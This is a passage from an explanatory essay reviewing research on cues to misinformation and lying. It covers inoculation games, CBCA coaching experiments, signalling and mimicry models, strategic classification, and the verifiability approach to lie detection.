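*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated Basol's trial with 353 Canadian students and more true tweets. Four teams ran the experiment separately. Playing *Bad News* reduced belief in false tweets by d = 0.58 and in true tweets by d = 0.51, and it had no detectable effect on how well participants told the two apart (measured by AUC). The data favoured no effect on this ability over some effect by about eight to one. However, three-quarters of the tweets were false, so a participant who noticed this had good reason to become more suspicious.

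The inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general.

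The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, writes that this analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He still hesitates because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false posts with unrealistically obvious signs, adding more experiments like them does not help. Stafford also points to a 2024 study by Emma Hoes and colleagues, which collected its own data and found that people became more suspicious but no better at telling true messages from false ones. Pfander, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, outlines another analysis that could help to resolve the conflict by pooling the raw data from trials of many kinds of intervention.

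Feedback may also improve the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, found that players were better at telling true posts from false ones when the games included exercises with feedback. Players can learn from feedback that they have wrongly doubted a true post, whereas a lesson about tricks gives them practice only in finding fault.

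The evidence is fairly strong that the videos teach people to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. In the six randomised trials, every manipulative post contained the technique and every neutral post lacked it, but the manipulative posts did not have to be false. A reader who always spots emotional language would get every answer right on posts like these. Spotting it helps the reader judge truth only to the extent that it is more common in false posts than in true ones. If half of all posts are false, and 60% of false posts and 30% of true posts are emotional, a reader who relies on this sign alone would judge truth correctly 65% of the time.

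### How common are the signs in true and false messages?

The largest comparison of emotional language is *The fingerprints of misinformation* (Carrasco-Farré, 2022), which analysed 92,112 articles. It compared factual news with clickbait, conspiracy theories, fake news, hate speech, junk science and rumours. On average, the misinformation relied ten times more on negative sentiment and appealed 37% more to morality. It was also 3% easier to read, and its vocabulary was 15% less varied.

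The tenfold difference is a ratio of averages. Such a ratio can be enormous when the average for factual news is close to zero, and it does not show how many individual articles a reader could classify correctly. Hester, Barrios and colleagues (2026) also report in *Searching for the Truth* that the articles came from just 194 websites, so the comparison partly measures each publisher's usual style. The signs could therefore mislead readers when a conspiracy website prints a true story in its usual furious tone or a sober newspaper gets something wrong. Hester and colleagues nevertheless advise readers to learn these signs to avoid misinformation, although a difference in averages is not enough to support that advice.

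Perhaps false messages are more emotional because of their subjects. A claim that a vaccine kills children is alarming however calmly someone writes it. In two experiments, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, varied how emotional the language was while keeping the false claim the same. Without a fact-check, people believed the more emotional version less. Readers already seem to distrust emotional language, at least in headlines. A deceiver who removes it may therefore be believed as much or more, though the calmer version might still spread less widely. Simpler messages are more viral, Carrasco-Farré notes in an LSE blog post, and a deceiver can write simply without sounding angry.

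The evidence on vague sourcing is thinner. Benjamin Horne and Sibel Adalı compared small collections of real and fake political news in *This Just In* (2017) and found fewer quotations in the fake articles. That fits the usual advice, but quotations are only a rough measure of sourcing. A fake article can quote an invented doctor by name, while a careful newspaper may attribute a true story to "officials" because its source would lose their job if named. Vague sourcing is an even weaker sign in ordinary social media posts, since honest people seldom cite anything when they share news with friends.

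Overconfidence has the least support of the three. In *Truth of Varying Shades* (2017), Hannah Rashkin and colleagues compared trusted news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The unreliable articles contained more superlatives and other exaggerations, as the guides would predict. But they also contained more hedging, while the trusted articles used more assertive words, perhaps because a reporter who has seen the documents can state plainly what they contain. A reader who took "may" and "possibly" as signs of honesty would have tended to trust the wrong articles. Research on spoken lies has similarly found that liars sound slightly less certain than honest people.

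Williams thinks the search for such signs is misguided from the start. In *Foolproof*, van der Linden calls the six techniques the "DNA" of misinformation. Williams, reviewing the book in Boston Review, replies that whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on how someone phrases it. Messages that aren't misinformation can use the same techniques. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is highly emotional, and feminists and anti-racists have polarised their societies. Senior members of the Catholic Church really did conspire to hide child abuse, so a reader who dismissed every conspiracy story would have dismissed a true one. *Foolproof* itself uses two of the techniques it teaches readers to distrust, since it tries to discredit people and warns of a dangerous virus.

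This shows that no technique proves a message false. But a warning sign can be useful without being proof, and Carrasco-Farré's averages suggest that negative emotion is more common in misinformation. Williams's point about cherry-picking is a stronger objection to relying on these signs. A propagandist who selects only the true stories that suit a false conclusion leaves nothing for the reader to notice in any single story, so the messages that deceive people most successfully may have the fewest signs.

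The inoculation researchers accept part of this criticism. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that emotional language is not necessarily manipulative, so they used sentiment analysis to check the posts in their trials. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that a writer can present the same content without exploiting emotion, and that inoculation only makes people more aware of attempts to manipulate their feelings. They add that misleading content that is not outright false can influence people more than fact-checked falsehoods do.

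That is a reasonable defence of teaching people about manipulation, but a weaker one of using the techniques to decide what to believe, which is how many public guides present them. The researchers also wrote or chose the false posts in these trials to display the techniques. Nobody was trying to write false messages that people who had seen the videos would fail to spot, although a deceiver can watch the videos and play *Bad News* for free.

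### The cost to honest people

One of the headlines in the YouTube test described a sick pensioner who begged for help at a hospital and received "TERRIBLE medical care only after ENORMOUS wait". Someone whose mother had really been treated like this might write the same words, capitals included. A reader who has learned to distrust emotional language will be more suspicious of her the more serious her complaint is.

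General suspicion leads readers to doubt a wider range of true messages. Williams argues that most people in well-studied Western countries get very little outright false news, so making them warier may do more harm than good. If one post in twenty is false and readers become equally more likely to reject any post, they will wrongly reject 19 more true posts for each additional false one they catch.

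Some people show the supposed signs of lying all the time in conversation. For *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (2022), Alliyza Lim, Robyn Young and Neil Brewer filmed interviews with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults, and about 1,400 people each watched one recording. The viewers rated the autistic adults as more deceptive and less credible, even though they were telling the truth. Autistic people often avoid eye contact, which many viewers would have taken for a sign of lying.

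Accents may have a similar effect. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar reported in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (2010) that listeners found trivia statements, such as "ants don't sleep", slightly less believable when spoken in a foreign accent. The speakers were reading sentences the experimenters had given them, so their own honesty should not have mattered. Later attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results, and the evidence is weaker than it is for autistic adults.

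Even a sign with some validity can lead to unfair judgments of such people. Uncertainty in words and voice, for example, has a d of 0.30. If it follows two bell curves of equal width, one for liars and one for honest speakers, a cut-off that flags 30% of liars will also flag about 20% of honest speakers. Some honest people hesitate more for an unrelated reason, such as speaking their third language. If their average is one standard deviation above that of other honest speakers, the same cut-off will flag 57% of them, nearly twice the rate for liars. If they learn to sound sure of themselves, they will instead show the confidence that some guides list as a red flag.

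When deceivers adapt, honest writers make up a larger share of the people under suspicion. In the earlier worked example, their share rose from 67% to 92% after the deceivers cut back on emotional language, even though the honest writers changed nothing.

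## What do liars change when they learn what is being watched?

Liars adjust their behavior even before anyone teaches them to, because they know the popular beliefs about eye contact and fidgeting. Some signs may look weak in the older research partly because liars were already controlling them. Coaching, which means telling liars before they speak which signs the judges will use, gives them better information.

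### What liars do without coaching

The psychologists Ekman and Friesen (1969), in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, argued that behaviour people can easily control is a poor guide to whether they are lying. They thought a deceiver usually has to hide the truth and put something false in its place. A depressed patient who wants to leave hospital, for example, must hide the sadness and act cheerful. People can do this best with their faces. The face can make many different expressions, quickly and in full view, so other people react to it and we learn to control it. People rarely comment on each other's feet, so Ekman and Friesen expected liars to neglect their feet and legs and give themselves away there.

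The face may still reveal a lie. Ekman (1988) quoted an earlier remark that the face is equipped "to lie the most and leak the most". A liar can put on a broad smile but may not be able to suppress microexpressions, which are too brief for most observers to notice.

Behaviour that is hard to control isn't necessarily informative, since a nervous honest person may jiggle a foot too. In 1974 Ekman and Friesen reported some evidence that observers judge deception better from the body than from the face. *Detecting Deceptive Communication from Verbal, Visual and Paralinguistic Cues* found the same result for lies about feelings but not for lies about facts. Fidgeting in general is only a weak sign of lying.

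Ekman and Friesen also noticed that liars watch their audience. A guilty prisoner giving evidence has to deceive the jurors while trying to judge whether they believe him. The communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon built their interpersonal deception theory, published in 1996, around this idea. They describe a lie as a conversation in which each side responds to the other. A suspicious listener frowns or repeats a question, and the liar notices and adjusts, perhaps by offering an explanation or acting more relaxed. The liar still shows some signs of strain, but one who starts stiffly can look more natural as the conversation goes on. If this is right, a suspicious questioner may help the liar improve.

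Studies have repeatedly found that people who answer probing questions come across as more honest. This seems to fit the theory, but it is weak evidence that liars adjust to suspicion, though they may well do so. In 2001, Levine and his colleague Steven McCornack showed viewers recorded interviews with and without the probing questions, keeping the speakers' behaviour the same. Viewers still rated the speakers who faced probing questions as more honest.

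Researchers have also asked people how they try to seem credible in interviews. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* (Vrij, Leal and Fisher, 2018) reports that liars and truth-tellers plan to control their body language in much the same way, by suppressing any nervousness, looking the interviewer in the eye and avoiding fidgeting. But truth-tellers plan to "tell it all", while liars plan to "keep it simple" and leave out anything incriminating. This may help explain why people judge lies with 52% accuracy when they can only see the speaker, but 63% when they can only hear the speaker.

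Liars adjust in different ways, which an average can hide. *The effect of lying upon foot and leg movement* mentions a 1976 experiment in which men made more eye contact when lying and women made less, so the overall amount hardly changed. Some liars keep their stories simple, but others have worked out that detail helps. In a 2007 study by Hartwig and colleagues, 22% of the liars who described their verbal strategies said they had tried to give a detailed story, and another common strategy was to avoid saying anything untrue.

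### Teaching liars the checklist

The psychologist Aldert Vrij and his collaborators ran most of the experiments on coaching. In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) randomly divided 45 people into three groups. The truth-tellers watched a video of an event and described it. The two groups of liars had only an outline of the video but had to describe it as if they had seen it. One of these groups first learned about Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), the checklist of 19 signs of honesty.

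The informed liars scored about as high on the checklist as the truth-tellers, and significantly higher than the uninformed liars. A statistical formula based on the scores could not separate the informed liars from the truth-tellers. A British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars truthful.

However, each group had only about 15 people. With groups that small, the researchers would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation roughly three times in four, so the informed liars may still have fallen somewhat short of the truth-tellers. Their lead over the uninformed liars is firmer evidence, because it was large enough to detect even with so few people.

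In *Will the truth come out?*, Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues (2002) tested participants aged from five to university age on an event they had taken part in. Truth-tellers scored higher than liars on Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) only when the liars knew nothing about it.

In 2004 the same team, Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, repeated the procedure with 180 people in *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*. Each truth-teller played Connect 4 with an experimenter. During the game someone came in, said a few words and wiped some formulas off a blackboard. The liars played no game. In the main version, the experimenter told them she had wiped the board herself, and asked them to pretend they had played Connect 4 and seen someone else do it. She promised students £5, and children £2 or a present, if they convinced an interviewer.

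Everyone received at least light coaching, in which the experimenter explained that a detailed account was more convincing. Half of the liars and half of the truth-tellers also received heavy coaching, which took less than ten minutes. It advised them to:

- include as many details as possible
- describe how people reacted to each other
- report what people said
- mention something unexpected, such as dropping game pieces on the floor
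- describe their own feelings
- describe the feelings of the person who wiped the board
- admit to forgetting small things
- correct themselves if they made a mistake

They then rehearsed with the experimenter, who asked about things they had left out. Trained coders who did not know who was lying scored the transcripts on 15 of the CBCA features. Other coders scored them for Reality Monitoring, the checklist based on how real memories differ from imagined ones. In the table, the CBCA averages with heavy coaching are estimates calculated from the other published averages.

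| Average score | Truth, light coaching | Lies, light coaching | Truth, heavy coaching | Lies, heavy coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBCA (0 to 15) | 6.50 | 5.80 | about 7.0 | about 6.6 |
| Reality Monitoring (0 to 5) | 3.95 | 2.65 | 3.60 | 2.95 |

With light coaching, truth-tellers outscored liars on Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) by about half a standard deviation. With heavy coaching, the gap was about 0.2 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. However, a direct test of whether coaching had changed the gap was not significant either, so these results don't establish that coaching destroyed the sign. Heavy coaching raised the scores of truth-tellers as well as liars, which helped to keep them apart.

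Honest witnesses outside a laboratory seldom rehearse with an expert, so comparing heavily coached liars with lightly coached truth-tellers is more realistic. Their averages were almost the same (about 6.6 and 6.5). Even among people with only light coaching, the checklist did not work well, classifying 60% of accounts correctly.

Reality Monitoring, which the coaching did not directly address, held up better. The gap between scores for truths and lies halved, from 1.30 points to 0.65, but remained significant. About half of this change came from truth-tellers, whose scores fell. Remarks that include reasoning, such as "because she was quite clever, she won the game", lower a speaker's Reality Monitoring score. Perhaps the advice to describe reactions and feelings, which made honest people more convincing on another checklist, encouraged such remarks.

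These total scores do not show which of the eight pieces of advice the liars managed to follow. The coders agreed well about how much conversation an account contained (a correlation of 0.83), but poorly about unexpected complications and self-corrections (0.35 for each). With agreement this low, it would be hard to tell whether liars had successfully faked a complication.

Liars seem to find it easier to change their words than their body language. In *Deceptive Responses*, Caso, Vrij and colleagues (2006) asked 128 Italian students to lie or tell the truth about having an object. Different groups first learned about verbal signs of deception, nonverbal signs, both or neither. They adapted what they said but failed to change how they moved. Concentrating on either speech or movement did not make the other worse. This fits Ekman and Friesen's view that people have less practice in controlling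 their bodies. But it gives judges little help if liars and truth-tellers barely differ in how they move.

### Signs that liars leave out on purpose

Uninformed liars might score low on CBCA because they can't invent the missing features, or because they think those features would make them look dishonest. Maier, Niehaus and colleagues investigated the second possibility in *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* (2018). They asked 135 people to imagine that they were late for work again and would lose a job they valued unless they could convince the boss with an invented excuse. Participants rated whether including each feature would make them more or less credible.

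Of the 24 features in the analysis, participants wanted to avoid 12 and include six, and had no clear preference about the other six. They tended to favour basic information that any story needs, such as when things happened. They wanted to avoid unusual details, unexpected complications and most features that make a speaker seem fallible, such as correcting oneself without being asked.

Mistaken beliefs like these keep a sign useful only until someone corrects them. A liar who avoids saying "I can't remember" because it sounds suspicious needs only one sentence of advice to correct this, and the heavy coaching in 2004 included that advice. Coaching may be less helpful to a liar who wants to add a complication but can't think of a believable one.

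The features liars want to include also depend on the lie. For the invented excuse, participants thought it would help to criticise themselves or make allowances for the person they accused. But in an earlier German study, 120 women who imagined making a false rape accusation to send a friend's attacker to prison wanted to avoid both. All of these participants only said what they would do. Maier and colleagues did not ask them to tell the lie, so some might have failed to produce the features they chose.

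### When reading about the signs made little difference

Two more recent papers seem to contradict the CBCA experiments. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, tested 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea. Truth-tellers described a trip they had made. Liars had 20 minutes and an internet connection to invent a trip to a city they had never visited. Some participants then read extracts from a research article about three signs:

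- complications, such as a cancelled boat, which truth-tellers report more often
- common knowledge details, such as seeing the Mona Lisa at the Louvre, which liars report more often
- self-handicapping strategies, which are excuses for not giving information and which liars also use more often

Some participants also read about the interview method, in which the interviewer plays a recording of someone describing a motor race in great detail and then asks the interviewee to tell their own whole story again. Vrij and colleagues expected informed liars to sound like truth-tellers, but found no evidence that they did.

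The task may have been too hard or the instructions unclear, so Vrij, Leal and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 209 and 221 students, reported in *The Effect of Using Countermeasures in Interpreter-Absent and Interpreter-Present Interviews* (2022). They added a plain summary of what a convincing story contains. In the first experiment, participants could bring notes and were interviewed through an interpreter, which gave them time to think. In the second, half had an interpreter and nobody could use notes. Once again, liars who had read about the three signs did not use them significantly differently from liars who had not.

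The averages suggest that some liars may have adapted. The table shows complications per person. In the first two rows, the figures for liars combine those who had read about the interview method with a similar number who had not.

| Experiment | Liars who had not read about the signs | Liars who had | Truth-tellers who had read nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, new complications in the second telling | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
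| 2022, first experiment | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 2022, second experiment | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

In all three experiments, informed liars reported about one more complication than other liars, though the difference in any one experiment could easily have arisen by chance. In the second 2022 experiment, informed liars reported slightly more complications than uninformed truth-tellers. This was partly because the truth-tellers had less to report, as their trips were a year old on average and pandemic restrictions had closed many attractions. The informed liars' stories still seemed less plausible than the truth-tellers' (4.1 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale).

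It therefore seems too early to call complications resistant to coaching, as Vrij and colleagues do. It is safer to conclude that reading an article helps liars much less than ten minutes of personal instruction and rehearsal. In each of the three experiments, about 30% of those who had read about complications still did not know that truth-tellers report more of them. Some may have understood the claim but not believed it, since liars tend to think that complications sound suspicious. In the 2004 experiment, by contrast, the experimenter gave examples, listened to a practice run and pointed out the gaps. A liar could also have a language model rewrite the story instead of learning how to do it.

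The informed liars in the second 2022 experiment made one change, mentioning more sources that an investigator could check, such as receipts, although they had read nothing about such sources. This was a risky way to seem credible because they had no receipts to show. In earlier research on such verifiable details, telling people what the investigator wanted widened the gap between truths and lies.

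Behavior that liars learn from one list can also count against them on another. In CBCA, admitting a lack of memory is a sign of honesty. But the 2020 experiment used self-handicapping as a warning sign, and one of its examples is a speaker who says that the trip was nearly a year ago and that they hardly remember the details.

### Who can fake the signs

Age made a large difference in the 2004 experiment. These are the average CBCA scores for liars and truth-tellers together:

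| Age group | Light coaching | Heavy coaching |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 5.29 | 5.31 |
| 11 to 12 | 5.63 | 6.94 |
| 14 to 15 | 6.36 | 7.13 |
| University students | 6.86 | 7.64 |

Coaching had no effect on the youngest children's CBCA scores, which is reassuring for courts that use CBCA to assess them, but their lesson was simpler and covered only three features. The researchers had tried the full version on young children in 2002 and stopped because some did not understand it. Vrij and colleagues think longer training might work. From age 11 upwards, a short lesson raised scores, and heavily coached 11- and 12-year-olds scored about as high as lightly coached students.

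Parents have more time to coach children than experimenters do. For *Adults' detection of deception in children* (2015), Warren, Bakhtiar and colleagues interviewed 96 children about injuries that needed hospital treatment, half of them real and half invented. Parents had coached half the children in each group over the previous four days. Undergraduates who read the transcripts could detect the lies of five- to seven-year-olds even after this coaching. But the parents were helping their children prepare a story, and had no checklist of warning signs to teach them.

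In the 2004 experiment, socially anxious liars got lower CBCA scores (a correlation of −0.39), while liars who were good at manipulating people got higher ones (0.29). Anxiety was almost unrelated to truth-tellers' scores (−0.02). A judge who relies on the checklist will therefore tend to catch socially anxious liars and miss manipulative ones. The correlations are modest, and for the youngest children they rely on parents' questionnaire answers, but the 2002 experiment found a similar pattern.

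None of the participants in the coaching experiments had much reason to lie well. Most risked, at worst, losing a few pounds or having to write a statement. A guilty suspect has far more at stake and might prepare for weeks, but might also be more anxious, so it is hard to say whether higher stakes would make the signs easier or harder to fake. Participants also lied only once, so they had no chance to learn from failure. A fraudster who tells the same story to a new victim every day can drop whatever raises doubts and keep whatever works, even without having heard of CBCA.

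## When does a sign keep working after liars know about it?

Heavily coached liars did well on CBCA partly because the advice was easy to follow. A liar can describe an invented conversation, or admit to having forgotten something, without obvious risk. A sign can survive coaching if faking it would leave deceivers worse off. Economists have studied such signs since Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973).

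### What faking costs

Spence asked how employers can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones when everyone claims to be productive. In a simple version of his answer, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive worker 1. A year of education teaches neither worker anything useful for the job, but it costs the unproductive worker 1 and the productive worker only 0.5, perhaps because productive people find studying easier.

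Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. The education raises anyone's pay by 1, but it costs productive people 0.75 and unproductive people 1.5, so only productive people get it. The sign works even though every applicant knows what employers are looking for. If employers asked for less than a year, unproductive people would study too, and if they asked for more than two years, nobody would.

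Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to trust in 2001, with honesty as the hidden quality. A sign of honesty separates honest speakers from deceivers when two conditions hold:

- cost of showing the sign for an honest speaker < benefit to the honest speaker of being believed
- cost of showing the sign for a deceiver > benefit to the deceiver of being believed

Faking a sign can take effort or money, or risk punishment, while honest speakers may face none of these. A witness who really bought lunch with a card loses nothing by saying so, but a liar who invents the payment could be caught if the police ask the bank.

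A sign can also work when it costs everyone the same, provided that honest people gain more from being trusted. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, analysed people who differ in how long they expect a business relationship to last. Those who expect many exchanges with the same partner prefer to deal honestly, and those who expect few prefer to cheat at once. Let R be the gain from one honest exchange, T the gain from cheating, P what each side gets if there is no trust, and δ the chance that a long-term partner will have another exchange. A sign that costs c separates the two kinds of people if

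R/(1 − δ) − P > c > T − P

The left side is what a long-term partner gains from being trusted, and the right side is what a cheat gains. If R is 5, T is 10, P is 2 and δ is 0.8, the long-term partner gains 23 and the cheat gains 8. A gift or guarantee that costs between 8 and 23 will therefore distinguish the two.

Przepiorka and Diekmann tested this in laboratories in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Most of their predictions held, but the chance to send a costly sign did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions lowered it. They think this is because many participants who could have gained by cheating were honest anyway. Where most people are already trustworthy, asking for proof burdens honest people and may achieve little.

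Honest people may also not bother to send a sign. In Gambetta and Székely's *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness* (2014), participants divided some money with another person, unaware that future partners would learn roughly how generous they had been. After learning this, they could make a second division, which the partners would see accurately. The stingiest and the most generous participants tended not to make one, while those in the middle were the most likely to, many of them to avoid being mistaken for the stingy ones. The experiment concerned generosity rather than lying, but it suggests caution about rules that count a missing sign of honesty against the speaker. A well-known specialist, for example, may not cite anything because her patients already trust her.

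### Faking a source

A deceiver who has been writing "experts say" can easily name an expert instead. Whether that is wise depends on how often readers check. Suppose the deceiver gains 10 by being believed and loses 100 if caught with a false source. If readers check 5% of sources, the expected loss is 5, so faking a source is worthwhile. If they check 20%, the expected loss is 20, which is more than the gain.

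The break-even point is 10%, or about 9% if a deceiver who is caught also loses the 10. Both figures double if half the checks miss the problem, as they might when the cited study exists but found something else.

The penalty for deception matters as much as the checking. Someone who lies in a police statement or an insurance claim may face prosecution, but the owner of an anonymous account can open another one the same day. If faking a sign takes no effort and getting caught brings no penalty, the deceiver gains from each reader who doesn't check, so readers would have to check every source to remove the incentive.

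### When some deceivers fake and some readers check

If checking stops all the fakes, it can't stay at 20% for long, because readers who never find a false source will stop checking. Deceivers can then start faking again. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this kind of contest in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013). His examples of mimics include a teenager with a fake driving licence and a Tutsi who pretended to be a Hutu to survive the Rwandan genocide. He compares mimicry to bluffing in poker, where a player who never bluffs misses opportunities and one who always bluffs gets called.

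In his model, the person facing a possible mimic decides whether to investigate. Let d be the cost of investigating, l the loss from accepting a mimic, and p the chance that a mimic survives the investigation. Investigating is worthwhile if the share of mimics among people showing the sign is greater than

d / (l × (1 − p))

This example again has 1,000 messages. Honest writers, who all cite real sources, send 800, and deceivers, who could each easily invent a source, send 200. A deceiver still gains 10 if believed, but forgoes that gain and loses 100 if caught. A reader loses 1 by checking a message and 20 by believing a false one, and checks always work. The threshold is therefore 1/20, or 5%.

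If all 200 deceivers cited false sources, they would make up 20% of the messages with sources, so readers would check. If none did, checking would be a waste of time. The contest settles where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, with about 42 false sources (5% of 842) and readers checking 9% of sources. This table shows what happens when one of the figures changes:

| Change | Deceivers citing a false source | Sources checked |
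|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 200 | 9% |
| Being believed is worth 20 to a deceiver, not 10 | 42 of 200 | 17% |
| Being caught costs a deceiver 10, not 100 | 42 of 200 | 50% |
| Believing a false message costs a reader 100, not 20 | 8 of 200 | 9% |
| A check costs a reader 5, not 1 | 200 of 200 | 0% |

The second and third rows are surprising because deceivers who have more to gain or less to lose don't fake more often in the long run. Readers respond by checking more. In the intermediate case, where some deceivers fake and some readers check, the amount of faking depends only on how much readers care about faking, how hard it is to check, and how often checks succeed.

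A citation remains useful in the first row even though every deceiver knows that readers look for one. Only 5% of messages with a citation are deceptive, compared with 20% of all messages. In the last row the citation is useless because checks are so expensive that readers lose less by believing everyone.

Deceivers may also fake a sign even when readers check everything, if checks often fail or the deceivers have little to lose. A Tutsi whom the killers will almost certainly find may as well try to pass as a Hutu, even if soldiers stop everyone at the roadblock.

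These results assume that readers know what share of citations are false. Few do, so most can't tell when checking has become worthwhile. Fearon also assumes that an investigation never mistakes an honest person for a mimic. On social media, a reader who exposes a false source does all the work of checking, while most of the benefit goes to others, so readers who consider only their own interests will check too little.

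### Allowing for faking in the rule

A judge who expects people to game a rule can set a stricter one. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied how to do this in *Strategic Classification* (2016). In their model, a player called Jury announces a rule, and a player called Contestant then decides whether it is worth changing the features that Jury will look at. For example, the number of books in a family's home may predict how well a child will do as a student, but if it counted towards admission, parents could buy books that nobody would read.

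Suppose an interviewer believes anyone who gives enough details. Honest people normally give 12 and liars give 4. Each extra detail takes anyone one unit of effort, and being believed is worth 10 units. A cut-off of 8, halfway between the groups, is useless because liars will add 4 details to reach it. If the cut-off is 15, honest people will add the 3 details they need, but liars won't add 11 because that takes more effort than being believed is worth.

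Here each extra detail costs liars and honest people the same. The rule works because honest people start closer to the cut-off.

If an extra detail costs only 0.1, the interviewer has to demand 105 details to keep the liars out. An honest person would then produce 93 more at a total cost of 9.3, almost everything there is to gain. If details cost nothing, no cut-off works. The interviewer also has to know what faking costs. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to calculate a nearly optimal rule for one natural family of costs, but proved that the problem is computationally intractable for costs in general.

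Not all honest people have 12 details to give. Someone who spent the evening alone may have three, and a stricter cut-off hurts that person most. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2019) found that a judge who becomes more accurate by accounting for gaming also makes it harder for deserving people to pass, and that the extra burden can fall hardest on groups already at a disadvantage.

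### The cost test applied to three warning signs

Emotional language fails the test because a deceiver can delete the capitals and the word "toxic" in a minute, and nobody will punish them for it. The only possible drawback for the deceiver is that the calmer message may persuade or spread less well, which the experiments on persuasion described later address. A mother writing about her sick child has to suppress a real feeling to sound calm, but someone inventing the child does not. Calm language could therefore be harder for honest writers than for deceivers, the opposite of what the theory requires.

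Overconfidence is about as easy to remove, since a deceiver can change "this cures migraine" to "many people find that this helps". The vaguer claim may even protect the deceiver, because it is hard to prove wrong.

Someone who makes a confident claim can lose credibility if it turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked participants to judge witnesses who had been sure or unsure about a piece of testimony that proved to be wrong. The error damaged the confident witnesses' credibility more, and afterwards the unsure witnesses could seem more credible.

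Confident people lose credibility for being wrong only if others learn about the error. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that confident advisers who proved inaccurate received low credibility ratings. When information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether they were accurate or not. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the adviser's record, which could have shown that the confidence was unjustified.

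The way people express confidence matters too. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues found that overconfident people made a better first impression than cautious people, whether they put their confidence into words or showed it only in their manner. Once participants saw how everyone had performed, they thought less of the people who had made overconfident statements than of the cautious ones. Those who had shown confidence only in their manner kept their advantage, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

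Confidence can be a sign of honesty when a speaker makes a specific claim, the audience will find out whether it was true, and the speaker will need that audience again. A local builder who promises to finish by Friday meets these conditions, but a stranger selling a miracle cure from a temporary website does not. Advice to distrust confident language treats both speakers the same, and it may push deceivers towards hedged claims that nobody can hold against them.

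Vague sourcing is the most promising of the three, because a deceiver who avoids it has to name a source, which readers can look up. The deceiver can still reduce the risk of getting caught by citing a source that few readers can get hold of, such as an out-of-print book. The arithmetic above also applies, so a named source is good evidence only where enough people check.

### The verifiability approach

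Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher based a lie detection method on the risk that a liar's story will be checked. They argue that a detailed story is more convincing, but any detail an investigator can check might expose the lie. They therefore expect liars to prefer details that nobody can check. For a liar, "I saw some joggers in the park" is safer than "I bumped into my friend George as I entered the park at 9:15".

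The verifiability approach is a method of counting the details in a statement that can be checked. A detail usually counts if it concerns something the speaker did with an identifiable person, something such a person witnessed, or something that left a record, such as a card payment or camera footage. The speaker doesn't have to name the person. If a student says she ordered a sandwich at a particular counter at a particular time, an investigator can find out who was serving.

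The first test, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher's *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (2014), used written statements by 38 people about what they had done in the previous half hour. Liars included fewer verifiable details than truth-tellers but about as many unverifiable ones.

*The verifiability approach* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) tested whether the method still works when people know about it, using written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 innocent people. Before writing, half of the participants learned that someone would check whether their details were verifiable. The warning led truth-tellers to give more verifiable details but had no such effect on liars, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. Warned truth-tellers gave 17.9 verifiable details on average and warned liars gave 7.0, a large difference (d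 = 1.14).

This differs from coaching in CBCA because the sign was harder and riskier for liars to supply than for honest people. Honest people often leave out a companion's name or a card payment because they don't realise that it matters. Once they know, they only have to remember it. The liars in this experiment had been stealing an exam, so they had no companion or payment to remember. They also learned from the warning what the judge wanted, but to supply it they would have had to invent evidence that could expose them.

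If this is right, publishing the method should do no harm. CREST's *A short guide to aid in deception detection* teaches interviewers to use it, and suspects can read the guide too.

### Does the result hold up?

A 2020 review found 13 published reports on the verifiability approach, all co-authored by at least one of the approach's three inventors. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) independently tested the approach in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*. After publicly registering their methods and predictions, they repeated the warned half of the experiment with 72 people in the Netherlands. Liars stole and copied a statistics exam, while truth-tellers went about their normal business on campus. All then had to convince an interviewer that they were innocent, for a chance to win €35.

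Truth-tellers again gave more verifiable details (7.2 versus 3.8), but the difference was less than half as large as before (d = 0.50). The truth-tellers had been out for only 15 minutes instead of 30, so they had less to report. Original studies also tend to overestimate effects, as they have for other signs of lying.

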